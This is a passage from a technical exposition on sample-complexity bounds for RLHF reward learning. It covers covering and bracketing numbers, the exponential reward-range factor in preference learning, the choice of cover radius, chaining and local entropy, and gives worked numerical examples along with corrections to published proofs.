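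$$\sum_{i}\big(\hat r(x_i,a_i)-r^*(x_i,a_i)\big)^2\le2\sum_i\xi_i\big(\hat r(x_i,a_i)-r^*(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

with both sums over all $m+n$ ratings. The error can therefore be large only if it lines up with the noise. For one fixed function $r'$ in the cover, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a relative of Bernstein's that allows later queries to depend on earlier ratings, makes that unlikely. After a union bound over the cover,

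$$\sum_i\xi_i\big(r'-r^*\big)\le B\sqrt{2\Lambda_\delta\sum_i(r'-r^*)^2}\quad\text{for every } r' \text{ in the cover.}$$

Replacing $\hat r$ by its nearest neighbour $r'$ changes the noise sum by at most $\varepsilon_c(m+n)B$. The quadratic lemma then gives

$$\sum_i(\hat r-r^*)^2\le16B^2\Lambda_\delta+4\varepsilon_c(m+n)B,$$

leaving out a smaller term from the same replacement under the square root. Apart from the radius term, the total squared error does not grow with the number of ratings, so the average error falls like one over that number.

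### The combined bound

The squared error on the second batch is at most the squared error on both batches together. Substituting it for $n\hat G$, with $\hat r$ and $r^*$ as the pair of functions, gives a constant of $2\times16+32/3$, which Zhao and colleagues round up to 43:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]\le\frac{43B^2}{n}\log\frac{2N(\varepsilon_c)}{\delta}+10\,\varepsilon_c\Big(1+\frac mn\Big)B.$$

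The bound holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, because each half of the argument can fail with probability $\delta$.

The first term is the error from choosing among $N(\varepsilon_c)$ functions with noisy data. It contains $B^2$ because squared errors have the units of squared rewards, and it is divided by $n$ alone because only the second batch comes from $\pi_1$. The second term is the error from the cover's coarseness. More data does not reduce it if $m$ and $n$ grow in proportion. The ratio $m/n$ appears because $\hat r$ fits both batches, so rounding errors from all $m+n$ ratings can add to the total, which the proof then divides by $n$.

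The printed radius term, $20\,\varepsilon_cB$, is slightly too small. Adding the terms above gives $(20+8m/n)\,\varepsilon_cB$, or $28\,\varepsilon_cB$ for equal batches. The difference hardly matters when the radius is small.

The constant 43, though, is larger than necessary. The paper's proof of the quadratic lemma establishes the stronger inequality $x^2\le2a+b^2$, which reduces 43 to 23. Ratings between 0 and $B$ also have less noise than the proof allows for, and accounting for this reduces the constant to about 11.

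### A worked example

Take linear rewards with 1,000 features, where the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and keep only the functions with values between 0 and 1. Let the two batches be the same size, with $\varepsilon_c=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.05$. The volume bound for linear classes gives

$$\log N(\varepsilon_c)\le1000\,\log(20{,}001)\approx9{,}900.$$

With a million ratings in each batch, the first term is about 0.426 and the radius term is 0.002, so the bound on the squared error is about 0.43. A learner that ignored the data and gave every response a reward of 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is true but no better than what we know without data. The bound drops below 0.25 at about 1.7 million ratings per batch.

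Reaching a squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1 per response, requires about 53 million ratings in the second batch and 106 million in total. The tighter constant of 11 would cut these numbers to roughly a quarter. Increasing the confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the requirement by only about 0.1%.

With unconstrained weights and ratings between 0 and 1, ordinary linear regression theory bounds the expected squared error on the rated responses by $d/(4n)$, which is 0.00025 for $d=1000$ and a million ratings. The first term of the covering bound is about 1,700 times larger. The constants contribute a factor of 43, the logarithm of the radius a factor of about 10, and overestimating the noise a factor of 4. The covering argument uses only the covering number of the linear class, so it works for any class with a finite covering number, but that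 generality makes the bound much looser here.

### Comparisons and bracketing numbers

When the data are comparisons, the learner maximises the likelihood of the observed choices. An ordinary cover can fail here because probabilities that are close together can have very different logarithms. For example, if $r$ gives an observed choice probability 0.001 and its neighbour in the cover gives it probability 0, the two log-likelihoods are infinitely far apart.

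Bracketing numbers avoid this. Let $P_r(y)$ be the probability that a reward function $r$ gives to outcome $y$ of a comparison, and let $P^*$ be the same for the true reward. Here a bracket of width $\varepsilon$ is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, whose gaps on the two outcomes of any comparison add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The bracketing number $N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of these brackets that enclose every $P_r$.

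As with tables, shifting each function in a cover down and up gives one bracket. A reward cover of radius $\varepsilon/2$ approximates each choice probability to within $\varepsilon/4$, so shifting the probabilities of both outcomes by $\varepsilon/4$ gives brackets of width $\varepsilon$, and $N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon/2)$. Zhan and colleagues use this construction for linear rewards.

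The upper functions do the work in the proof. Let $\bar g$ be the upper function of a bracket. It is at least as large as every $P_r$ in the bracket, and its values on the two outcomes sum to at most $1+\varepsilon$, so it is almost a probability distribution. For one comparison, the expected value of $\sqrt{\bar g(y)/P^*(y)}$ is

$$\sum_y\sqrt{\bar g(y)P^*(y)}\le1+\frac\varepsilon2-\frac12\mathcal H^2,\qquad \mathcal H^2=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\bar g(y)}-\sqrt{P^*(y)}\Big)^2.$$

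$\mathcal H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance from earlier. Multiply these square roots over $n$ independent comparisons, apply Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity rarely exceeds its mean many times over) and take a union bound over the brackets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every bracket satisfies

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{\bar g(y_i)}{P^*(y_i)}\le\log\frac{N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)}{\delta}+\frac{n\varepsilon}2-\frac n2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal H^2].$$

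For the bracket containing the fitted model, the left side cannot be negative, since the fitted model makes the data at least as likely as the truth does and $\bar g$ is larger still. Rearranging,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal H^2]\le\frac{2\log(N_{[\,]}(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

Zhan and colleagues set $\varepsilon=1/n$ and state the result as a bound on the choice probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_{\hat r}-P^*\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{c\,\log(N_{[\,]}(1/n)/\delta)}{n},$$

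with an unspecified constant $c$, where the difference is between the probabilities of preferring the first response. The reward range does not multiply this bound. It can enter only through the logarithm of the bracketing number, which for linear rewards grows at most like $d$ times the logarithm of the range.

Zhao and colleagues need only an ordinary cover. Because $\log\sigma$ has slope between 0 and 1, changing a reward function by $\varepsilon_c$ changes the log-likelihood of each comparison by at most $2\varepsilon_c$. The infinite gap described above cannot occur when rewards are bounded.

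### From choice probabilities to rewards

Developers want accurate rewards, and the logistic function flattens out when one response is much better than the other. Its slope is

$$\sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)=\frac1{2+e^u+e^{-u}}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, differences lie between $-B$ and $B$, where the slope is smallest at the ends. The mean value theorem then gives, for any two reward differences $u$ and $v$ in that range,

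$$|u-v|\le\kappa\,|\sigma(u)-\sigma(v)|,\qquad \kappa=2+e^B+e^{-B}.$$

At $B=5$, the factor $\kappa$ is about 150. Equivalently, $\kappa=1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the most lopsided choice probability the reward range allows. If people can prefer one response to another 99% of the time, $\kappa$ is at least 101, and at 99.9% it is at least 1,001.

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the same expression for tasks with $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. People compare whole sequences in this setting, so $B=H$, and $\kappa$ is about 485 million at just 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues point out that long tasks can avoid this if people instead compare single actions by how well things would go afterwards under the best policy. Then $\kappa$ depends on how much one action can matter, which may be far less than the total reward.

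### Once or squared

Squaring the mean value inequality bounds the squared error in reward differences by $\kappa^2$ times the squared error in probabilities. Zhan and colleagues use this bound, so the number of comparisons in their main theorem grows with $\kappa^2$, which is about 22,600 at $B=5$. They compare it with a theorem by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) for linear rewards, where the number grows like $e^{4M}$ if $M$ is the largest possible absolute reward. Rewards between $-M$ and $M$ can differ by up to $2M$, so $\kappa$ grows like $e^{2M}$ and $\kappa^2$ grows like $e^{4M}$, which matches that theorem.

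In Zhao and colleagues' theorem for comparisons, the sample sizes contain a single factor of $e^B$. That rate is correct, but the printed proof does not establish it. Its last step replaces the squared difference between choice probabilities with $e^{-B}$ times the squared difference between rewards. The slope relating these differences must also be squared, which would give $e^{-2B}$.

Stopping one line earlier, while the proof still measures error in squared Hellinger distance, repairs it. Write a choice probability $\sigma(u)$ as $\sin^2\phi$. As $u$ changes, the angle $\phi$ moves at a rate of $\tfrac12\sqrt{\sigma'(u)}$, which is at least $1/(2\sqrt\kappa)$. The Hellinger distance between two choice distributions is twice the sine of half the angle between them, and the angle is at most a right angle. It follows that

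$$(u-v)^2\le\frac{\pi^2}2\,\kappa\,\mathcal H^2.$$

Since $\kappa\le4e^B$, this gives the rate in the theorem with a larger constant.

The square disappears because lopsided comparisons have less noise as well as a flatter slope. The outcome of a single comparison has variance $\sigma'(u)$, so the information it carries about $u$ is the squared slope divided by the variance, which is again $\sigma'(u)$. To estimate one reward difference with a standard error of 0.1, a learner needs about 400 comparisons if the two responses have equal rewards and about 15,000 if their rewards differ by 5. No analysis can remove the remaining, unsquared factor when every comparison in the dataset is this lopsided.

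The difference between $\kappa$ and $\kappa^2$ is large in practice. If we stretch the 1,000-feature class so that its rewards run from 0 to 5 and collect ten million comparisons, the bracketing argument limits the squared Hellinger distance to about 0.0039. The resulting bound on the mean squared error in reward differences is about 2.9 with a single factor of $\kappa$ and about 87 with $\kappa^2$. Guessing that all responses are equally good has an error of at most 25, so only the single-factor bound improves on it.

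### Weakening the exponential factor

In online learning, the learner chooses which responses to compare over $T$ rounds, and theorems bound its regret, the sum of its suboptimality gaps over these rounds. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$ for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors. A number of rounds proportional to $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ is therefore enough to bring the average gap below a target $\epsilon$. Earlier regret bounds of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ give $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$.

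Changing the model of human choice removes the problem by assumption. Wu and Sun mention a link in which the probability of preferring a response is $(1+u)/2$ for a reward difference $u$ between $-1$ and 1. Its slope is one half everywhere, so $\kappa=2$. But this link requires total rewards to be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the model is no longer Bradley–Terry.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) keeps a curved link but replaces the smallest slope over the whole range with a local constant, which depends on the problem and can be much more favourable. This requires self-concordance, which limits how quickly the slope can change. The logistic function satisfies it because $|\sigma''|\le\sigma'$.

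*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) improves on this with the first online algorithm of its kind whose sample complexity does not grow exponentially with the reward range. Researchers had conjectured that this growth might be unavoidable. The paper argues that it is a limitation of the earlier algorithms themselves, which better analysis alone would not remove. The problem arises in practice because one language-model response is often so much better than another that nearly everyone prefers it, and the Bradley–Terry model can express that only with a large $B$.

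According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this line of work avoids the exponential by optimising preference regret instead of reward regret. Preference regret measures how far the learner's responses fall short in their probability of winning comparisons. These probabilities stay between 0 and 1 whatever the reward range, so the learner can reduce preference regret without first converting them to rewards.

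Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, move $\kappa$ out of the leading term for general reward classes, in a setting without a KL penalty. Their algorithm picks the pair of responses that maximises the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. As the estimates improve, both responses come close to the best one. Their difference approaches zero, where the logistic slope is at its maximum of one quarter and comparisons are most informative. The regret bound is of order

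$$\sqrt{4T\,d_\sigma\log(N_T/\delta)}+\kappa\,d_\sigma^2\log(N_T/\delta),$$

apart from further logarithms. $N_T$ is a covering number at radius $1/T$, and $d_\sigma$ is a form of eluder dimension, a measure of how often new queries can still surprise a learner whose candidates all fit the past data.

The paper concludes that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards. This holds for the leading term of the bound, but that term can take many rounds to become the largest. For linear rewards the bound becomes $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$. With 10 features and $\kappa=150$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the $\kappa$ term is larger until about 225 million rounds. The algorithm nevertheless had lower regret than three earlier methods in simulations with 10 features, 30 possible actions and 2,000 rounds, so the worst-case term probably overstates the regret from early learning.

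All of these improvements depend on choosing which responses to compare or on assumptions about how people choose. For a fixed dataset of lopsided comparisons, the error bound still includes one factor of $\kappa$.

### The class of reward differences

Because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward for a prompt, a bound for them can only say that $\hat r$ is accurate up to a shift $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt. The result from Zhao and colleagues, for comparisons between two independent responses from a policy $\pi$, has the form

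$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\hat r-r^*-b(x))^2\big]\le O\!\left(\frac{e^B\log(N(\varepsilon_c)/\delta)}n+e^B\varepsilon_c\right),$$

where $b(x)$ is the average error of $\hat r$ on responses to $x$. The step from differences to shifted rewards is an identity. If $\Delta=\hat r-r^*$, the mean of $(\Delta(x,a_1)-\Delta(x,a_2))^2$ over two independent responses is twice the variance of $\Delta(x,a)$ for that prompt. The exponential also multiplies the radius term here, so the proof needs a finer cover than it does for ratings.

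The shift does not affect the KL-regularised policy, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels it. In other algorithms, the learner has to remove it explicitly. In Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, the learner plans for the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, and subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution so that only reward differences matter. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also uses differences throughout, and bounds their summed squared error over the observed comparisons by $2e\log(N_RT/\delta)$, where $N_R$ measures the size of the reward class.

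The natural class to cover is therefore the set $\Delta R$ of functions $r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2)$ with $r$ in $R$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define this class and take the covering number of the log-losses that it produces. The log-loss has slope at most 1 in the reward difference, so a cover of $\Delta R$ gives a cover of the losses with the same radius. A cover of $R$ with radius $\varepsilon/2$ in turn gives a cover of $\Delta R$ with radius $\varepsilon$, so

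$$N_{\Delta R}(\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon/2).$$

Covering reward differences instead of rewards lowers the metric entropy only slightly for a table with many responses to each prompt, but it can lower it much more for other classes. Suppose a reward model adds an arbitrary prompt-dependent score $h(x)$, between 0 and one half, to a linear reward with $d$ features. With infinitely many prompts, $N(\varepsilon)$ is infinite at every radius below one quarter, so a bound that uses it is vacuous. But the score cancels in every comparison, so $\Delta R$ contains only linear functions, and its metric entropy is at most $d\log(1+4/\varepsilon)$ when the features and weights have length at most 1.

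## How does the bound change with the radius of the cover?

A smaller cover radius reduces the rounding error in the bound from Zhao and colleagues but increases the metric entropy. For linear rewards, the best radius is easy to find, and choosing one that is too small makes the bound only slightly larger. For smooth rewards, the radius affects how fast the bound falls as the amount of data grows, and a proof that uses only one radius can give a much slower rate than the best methods achieve.

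### The trade-off for linear rewards

Take the 1,000-feature linear class again, with rewards between 0 and 1, $\delta=0.05$ and ten million ratings in each of the two batches. The bound on the mean squared error is

$$\frac{43}{n}\log\frac{2N(\varepsilon_c)}{\delta}+20\,\varepsilon_c,\qquad \log N(\varepsilon_c)\le1000\log\Big(1+\frac2{\varepsilon_c}\Big).$$

| Cover radius | Metric entropy, at most | First term | Radius term | Bound |
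|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,045 | 0.013 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 0.01 | 5,303 | 0.023 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 7,601 | 0.033 | 0.02 | 0.053 |
| 0.0002 | 9,210 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| 0.0001 | 9,904 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 0.0000001 | 16,811 | 0.072 | 0.000002 | 0.072 |
| 0.00000001 | 19,114 | 0.082 | 0.0000002 | 0.082 |

At a radius of 0.1 the bound is vacuous, because it is eight times the error of 0.25 guaranteed by always guessing 0.5. The data are the same in every row, and least squares searches the whole class whatever the radius. The cover is used only in the proof, so every bound in the table is valid, including the smallest.

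To find the minimum, note that $\log(1+2/\varepsilon_c)$ changes almost exactly like $-\log\varepsilon_c$ when the radius is small. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives

$$\varepsilon_c^*=\frac{43\,B\,d}{10\,(m+n)},$$

which is about 0.0002 here. The best radius is therefore proportional to the number of features per rating. At that radius the rounding error contributes $43B^2d/n$, or 0.0043, about a tenth of the total. (With the corrected radius term of $28\,\varepsilon_c$ from earlier, the best radius is 0.00015 and the bound is 0.045.)

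Too large a radius raises the bound more than one too small by the same factor. A radius ten times the best one raises the bound from 0.044 to 0.072, because the rounding error grows in proportion to the radius. A radius one-tenth of the best one raises it only to 0.050.

### Why papers can use 1/n

Because of this asymmetry, authors can set the radius to $1/n$ without finding the radius that minimizes the bound. The rounding error is then of order $B/n$, which is negligible next to the first term, and the metric entropy of a linear class is at most $d\log(1+2n)$. In the example, the bound at this radius is 0.072, about 1.7 times the minimum. Ten times as much data would raise the metric entropy at $1/n$ by only 14%, so dividing by $n$ would still make the bound much smaller.

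Li and colleagues take this route in their 2023 paper on learning from choices that people make over $H$ steps. Their theorem bounds the squared error in the fitted choice probabilities by a constant times

$$\frac{\log\big(H\,N(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}.$$

Converting probabilities into values then multiplies the bound by $H^2e^{2H}|A|^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. This factor multiplies both the estimation error and the rounding error, so it is not a reason to use a radius below $1/n$.

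The radius matters even less in the parameter-counting bound for deep networks. For the 7-billion-weight network considered earlier, reducing the radius from a thousandth to a billionth raises the bound on the metric entropy by less than 5%.

### How small the radius must be for a good policy

Zhao and colleagues do not use $1/n$. They start from a target $\epsilon$ for the suboptimality gap of the trained policy and choose a radius that is small enough to reach it. For ratings their choice is

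$$\varepsilon_c=\min\left\{\frac{\epsilon}{2(1+1/c)B},\ \frac{1}{8(1+c)B\,\eta^2D^2}\right\},\qquad c=\frac nm.$$

For comparisons, $e^B$ replaces $B$ in both places.

The first expression keeps the rounding error small compared with the target. The second comes from the intermediate policy, which collects the second batch. For that policy to be useful in the proof, the fitted reward must be within $1/\eta$ of the truth on every response the reference policy can give. But the data control only the average error under the reference policy. The coverage coefficient $D^2$ connects the two. It is the largest possible ratio of the squared difference between two reward functions at a single response to their average squared difference under the reference policy. The average squared error and the rounding error therefore both have to be below $1/(\eta^2D^2)$.

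The theorem calls $c$ a constant, but its sample sizes determine it. Up to constants, $m$ is $\eta^2D^2B^2\log N(\varepsilon_c)$ and $n$ is $(\eta/\epsilon)B^2\log N(\varepsilon_c)$, so $c$ is about $1/(\eta D^2\epsilon)$. Substituting this makes the second expression smaller than the first by a factor of $4\eta$, and the radius becomes

$$\varepsilon_c=\frac1{8B\,(\eta^2D^2+\eta/\epsilon)}.$$

The bracket is proportional to the total number of ratings divided by $B^2\log N(\varepsilon_c)$, so the required radius is of order $B\log N(\varepsilon_c)/(m+n)$. For linear rewards, this matches the minimising radius found above up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. A theorem that sets a target accuracy and one that fixes the sample size lead to nearly the same cover.

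For the linear class with $B=1$, $\eta=10$, $D^2=1000$ and a target of 0.01, the formula gives a radius of about $1.2\times10^{-6}$. The metric entropy is then at most 14,300, compared with 5,300 at a radius equal to the target. If people give comparisons instead and the rewards run from 0 to 5, the radius falls to about $8\times10^{-9}$ and the bound on the metric entropy rises to 20,900. Of that increase, 5,000 comes from the factor $e^B$ and the rest from stretching the class to the wider reward range.

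These increases are modest because the metric entropy grows only logarithmically as the radius shrinks. If it grew like $1/\varepsilon$ instead, shrinking the radius from 0.01 to 0.0000012 would multiply it by about 8,000.

### Smooth rewards

For classes of smooth functions, the metric entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$, where $p$ is the number of input features divided by the number of bounded derivatives. Leaving out constants, the bound has the form

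$$\frac{\varepsilon^{-p}}n+\varepsilon .$$

The two terms are equal when $\varepsilon=n^{-1/(1+p)}$, and the squared error is then of the same order. With $p=2$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, so dividing the squared error by ten takes a thousand times as much data.

For the trained policy, the gap is at most of order $\eta$ times the squared error, so a target gap of $\epsilon$ requires a squared error of about $\epsilon/\eta$. The number of ratings in the second batch then grows like $(\eta/\epsilon)^{1+p}$. Zhao and colleagues describe their sample complexity as $O(1/\epsilon)$, which is accurate up to logarithms for finite, tabular and linear classes. For a smooth class, the covering number adds a factor of $(1/\epsilon)^p$.

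Part of this cost comes from the proof. When the proof replaces the fitted reward $\hat r$ with its nearest neighbour in the cover, it allows for noise that lines up perfectly with the rounding error on every rating. The resulting error is linear in the radius. A different learner avoids it by searching only the cover. If $r'$ is the function in the cover nearest to the truth, $\hat r$ fits the ratings at least as well as $r'$ does, and expanding the squares gives

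$$\sum_i(\hat r-r^*)^2\le\sum_i(r'-r^*)^2+2\sum_i\xi_i(\hat r-r').$$

The first sum on the right is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. The noise term now involves only pairs of functions in the cover, so the union bound handles it without rounding. The quadratic lemma from earlier then bounds the mean squared error on the rated responses by a constant times

$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{B^2\log N(\varepsilon)}n .$$

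Leaving out constants again, the two terms balance when

$$n\varepsilon^2=\log N(\varepsilon).$$

Statisticians call the solution a critical radius. For smooth classes it is $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, which gives a squared error of $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. At $p=2$ the squared error is $n^{-1/2}$, so reaching 0.01 takes on the order of ten thousand ratings, compared with a million under the linear rounding term.

For linear rewards, the same change makes little difference. If the radius term in the first table were $20\,\varepsilon_c^2$ rather than $20\,\varepsilon_c$, the best radius would be about 0.01 and the bound would be 0.025 instead of 0.044.

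Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, trace the critical-radius equation to work by Le Cam, Ibragimov and Has'minskii, and Birgé. Yang and Barron (1999) showed that, under certain conditions, the equation's solution gives the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve. Prasadan and Neykov (2024), in *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints*, list two of these conditions: the functions must share a bound, and the class must be about as complicated near any one function as it is overall.

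A term linear in the radius can be correct when realisability fails. Suppose the true reward is at distance 0.3 from the class, and rounding the nearest function to the cover moves it 0.01 further away. The squared error rises by 0.0061, from 0.09 to 0.0961, whereas the same rounding would add only 0.0001 if the function started at the true reward. Rakhlin and colleagues show that, without realisability, a method that combines only the functions in a cover gets a rate no better than $n^{-1/(1+p)}$. The theorems of Zhao and colleagues assume realisability, so this does not explain their linear term.

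### Chaining

Searching only a cover is impractical because nobody can list its functions for a realistic reward model. Chaining improves the analysis of ordinary least squares by using covers at many radii.

Take covers with radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to some smallest radius $\alpha$, and let $r_k$ be the function nearest to $r$ in the cover of radius $2^{-k}$. Then

$$r=r_0+(r_1-r_0)+(r_2-r_1)+\dots+(r_K-r_{K-1})+(r-r_K).$$

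Each link $r_k-r_{k-1}$ has size at most $3\times2^{-k}$, and there are at most $N(2^{-k})^2$ different links at that level. For a fixed link, the average of noise times the link is typically of order $2^{-k}/\sqrt n$. A union bound over all these links raises this to about $2^{-k}\sqrt{\log N(2^{-k})/n}$. There are many fine links, but they are short, so this average stays small for each of them. Only the last piece, $r-r_K$, needs the pessimistic assumption that noise and rounding error line up, and it adds at most $\alpha$.

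Adding up the levels gives Dudley's entropy integral, named after the mathematician R. M. Dudley. In the version that Rakhlin and colleagues use, the left side is the Rademacher complexity of the class, the average over random signs $s_i=\pm1$ of the best match that a function in the class can achieve with those signs:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{r\in R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ns_i\,r(x_i,a_i)\le\inf_{\alpha\ge0}\left\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log N_2(\rho)}\,d\rho\right\}.$$

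As before, the subscript 2 marks root-mean-square distance, here over the sample, and a sup-norm bound can replace $N_2$.

If $p<2$, the integral is finite even with $\alpha=0$, and the whole expression is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The better rate for squared error comes from applying the integral only to functions near the truth. Within a distance $\gamma$ of $r^*$, the class can match the noise by at most about

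$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^\gamma\rho^{-p/2}\,d\rho=\frac{\gamma^{1-p/2}}{(1-p/2)\sqrt n}.$$

A least-squares fit can end up at distance $\gamma$ from the true function only if fitting the noise lowers the squared loss by at least $\gamma^2$, the amount the error adds. Setting the two amounts equal gives $\gamma^2$ of order $n^{-2/(2+p)}$. The critical-radius equation gives the same rate, but here the algorithm doesn't use a cover.

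*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) sets out this recipe for general losses and bounds the critical radius through metric entropy. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the smallest average loss on the data, and least squares is one example. *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) points out that errors typically fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$ for classes of this size, though such rates had surprised researchers working on classification.

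### When the exponent is above two

If $p>2$, the integral is infinite at $\alpha=0$. At finer levels, the number of links grows faster than their length shrinks, so the finest levels contribute the most. Stopping at $\alpha$ gives about $\alpha^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$, which does not depend on $\gamma$, so considering only functions near the truth no longer helps. Balancing this against $\alpha$ gives $\alpha=n^{-1/p}$ and a squared-error bound of the same order.

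The table compares the rates and gives the approximate number of ratings needed for a squared error of 0.01. The numbers omit constants and logarithms, so only comparisons across a row are meaningful.

| Exponent $p$ | One cover, linear radius term | Least squares with chaining | Critical-radius equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$: $10^4$ | $n^{-2/3}$: $10^3$ | $n^{-2/3}$: $10^3$ |
| 2 | $n^{-1/3}$: $10^6$ | $n^{-1/2}$: $10^4$ | $n^{-1/2}$: $10^4$ |
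| 5 | $n^{-1/6}$: $10^{12}$ | $n^{-1/5}$: $10^{10}$ | $n^{-2/7}$: $10^7$ |
| 10 | $n^{-1/11}$: $10^{22}$ | $n^{-1/10}$: $10^{20}$ | $n^{-1/6}$: $10^{12}$ |

A reward with 10 features and two bounded derivatives is in the third row.

The difference between the last two columns can reflect a real weakness of least squares. Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, report that its worst-case error for $p>2$ lies between these two rates, with some classes attaining the slower rate and others the faster. Their example is the class of convex functions of $d$ features with limited slope, for which $p=d/2$. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case error of least squares for $d \ge 5$ falls like $n^{-2/d}$, while the best possible rate is $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. For $d=10$, these are the two rates in the third row.

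Least squares falls behind because a rich class contains functions that fit the noise at fine scales, and least squares can select them. For convex classes of bounded functions, Kur and Rakhlin prove that the squared error on the rated inputs is, up to a small correction, at least 1/64 of the square of the average amount by which the class can match pure noise. This holds for every true function in the class, even a simple one.

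Rakhlin and colleagues give a method that reaches $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ for every $p$ under realisability. It uses a third of the data to divide the class into cells around the functions in a cover of radius $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, another third to run least squares within each cell, and the rest to combine the results. Realisability can fail slightly without changing the rate. With $p=5$ and ten million ratings, the true function's squared distance from the class can be anything below about 0.01. Larger distances add to the error relative to the best function in the class, but only up to about 0.04, again ignoring constants.

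Least squares can reach the best rate for some classes with $p>2$. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) proves this for classes built from sets. It attributes the long-standing pessimism about least squares when $p>2$ to a counterexample by Birgé and Massart.

### Covering only functions near the truth

For linear rewards, the critical-radius equation gives a squared error of about $d\log(n/d)/n$, while ordinary linear regression achieves $d/n$. The unnecessary logarithm comes from covering the whole class at a fine scale, including functions that a moderate amount of data has already ruled out.

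Local entropy leaves those functions out. For a constant $k>1$, Prasadan and Neykov define

$$M_{\mathrm{loc}}(\varepsilon)=\sup_{r\in R}M\big(\varepsilon/k,\ \{r'\in R:\|r'-r\|_2\le\varepsilon\}\big),$$

where $M$ is the packing number and distance is the root-mean-square difference under the data distribution. Local entropy is the logarithm of $M_{\mathrm{loc}}$. It measures how many distinguishable functions remain once the learner knows the truth to within $\varepsilon$ and wants to know it $k$ times more precisely. Their theorem puts the minimax squared error at $\varepsilon^{*2}$, up to constants and never above the squared diameter of the class, where

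$$\varepsilon^*=\sup\{\varepsilon\ge0:\ n\varepsilon^2\le\log M_{\mathrm{loc}}(\varepsilon)\}.$$

For a linear class, the volume argument gives $\log M_{\mathrm{loc}}(\varepsilon)\le d\log(1+2k)$ at every radius $\varepsilon$. With $d=1{,}000$ features and $k=10$, this bound is about 3,000. The squared error is of order $d/n$, with no logarithmic factor.

For smooth classes, local entropy is smaller than the full metric entropy by only a constant factor, because most of the complexity is in the finest details, which remain unknown even when the true function is known approximately. We can cover the class at radius $\varepsilon/k$ by taking a cover at radius $\varepsilon$ and then covering the neighborhood of each of its members, so local entropy is at least roughly $\log N(\varepsilon/k)-\log N(\varepsilon)$. If $\log N(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^{-p}$, that difference is $(k^p-1)\varepsilon^{-p}$,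 which is of the same order as the full metric entropy.

The theorem requires a star-shaped class, meaning that the straight line from some central function to any other function in the class stays inside the class. Linear rewards with bounded weights qualify. So do networks with bounded weights and a linear last layer, since shrinking that layer shrinks the output towards zero. The method that achieves the rate builds a tree of ever finer local packings and uses the data to choose a path down it. Prasadan and Neykov acknowledge that they know of no efficient way to compute the method as stated.

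They assume ratings with Gaussian or similarly well-behaved noise. *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) extends the approach to a broad set of exponential families, including the distribution of a comparison's yes-or-no outcome. In the Bradley–Terry model, the natural parameter of that distribution is the difference between the two rewards, so the extension is a promising starting point for a local-entropy theorem about preferences.

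### What RLHF papers use

The bounds from Zhao et al., Li et al., and Zhan et al. each use covers or brackets at a single scale. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) instead uses local Rademacher complexity to prove a fast rate for a method that guards against shifts in the preference data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) avoids choosing a radius by bounding the Rademacher complexity of a linear class directly. This bound uses the complexity of the whole class, not just the part near the truth, so the Rademacher term falls only as one over the square root of the sample size.

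Papers on smooth rewards often approximate the true reward with a neural network whose size grows with the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a theorem by Schmidt-Hieber, which shows that a network with about $\varepsilon^{-p}$ nonzero weights, up to a logarithmic factor, can approximate any such reward to within $\varepsilon$. Luo and colleagues likewise choose the network's depth and width according to the smoothness of the reward.

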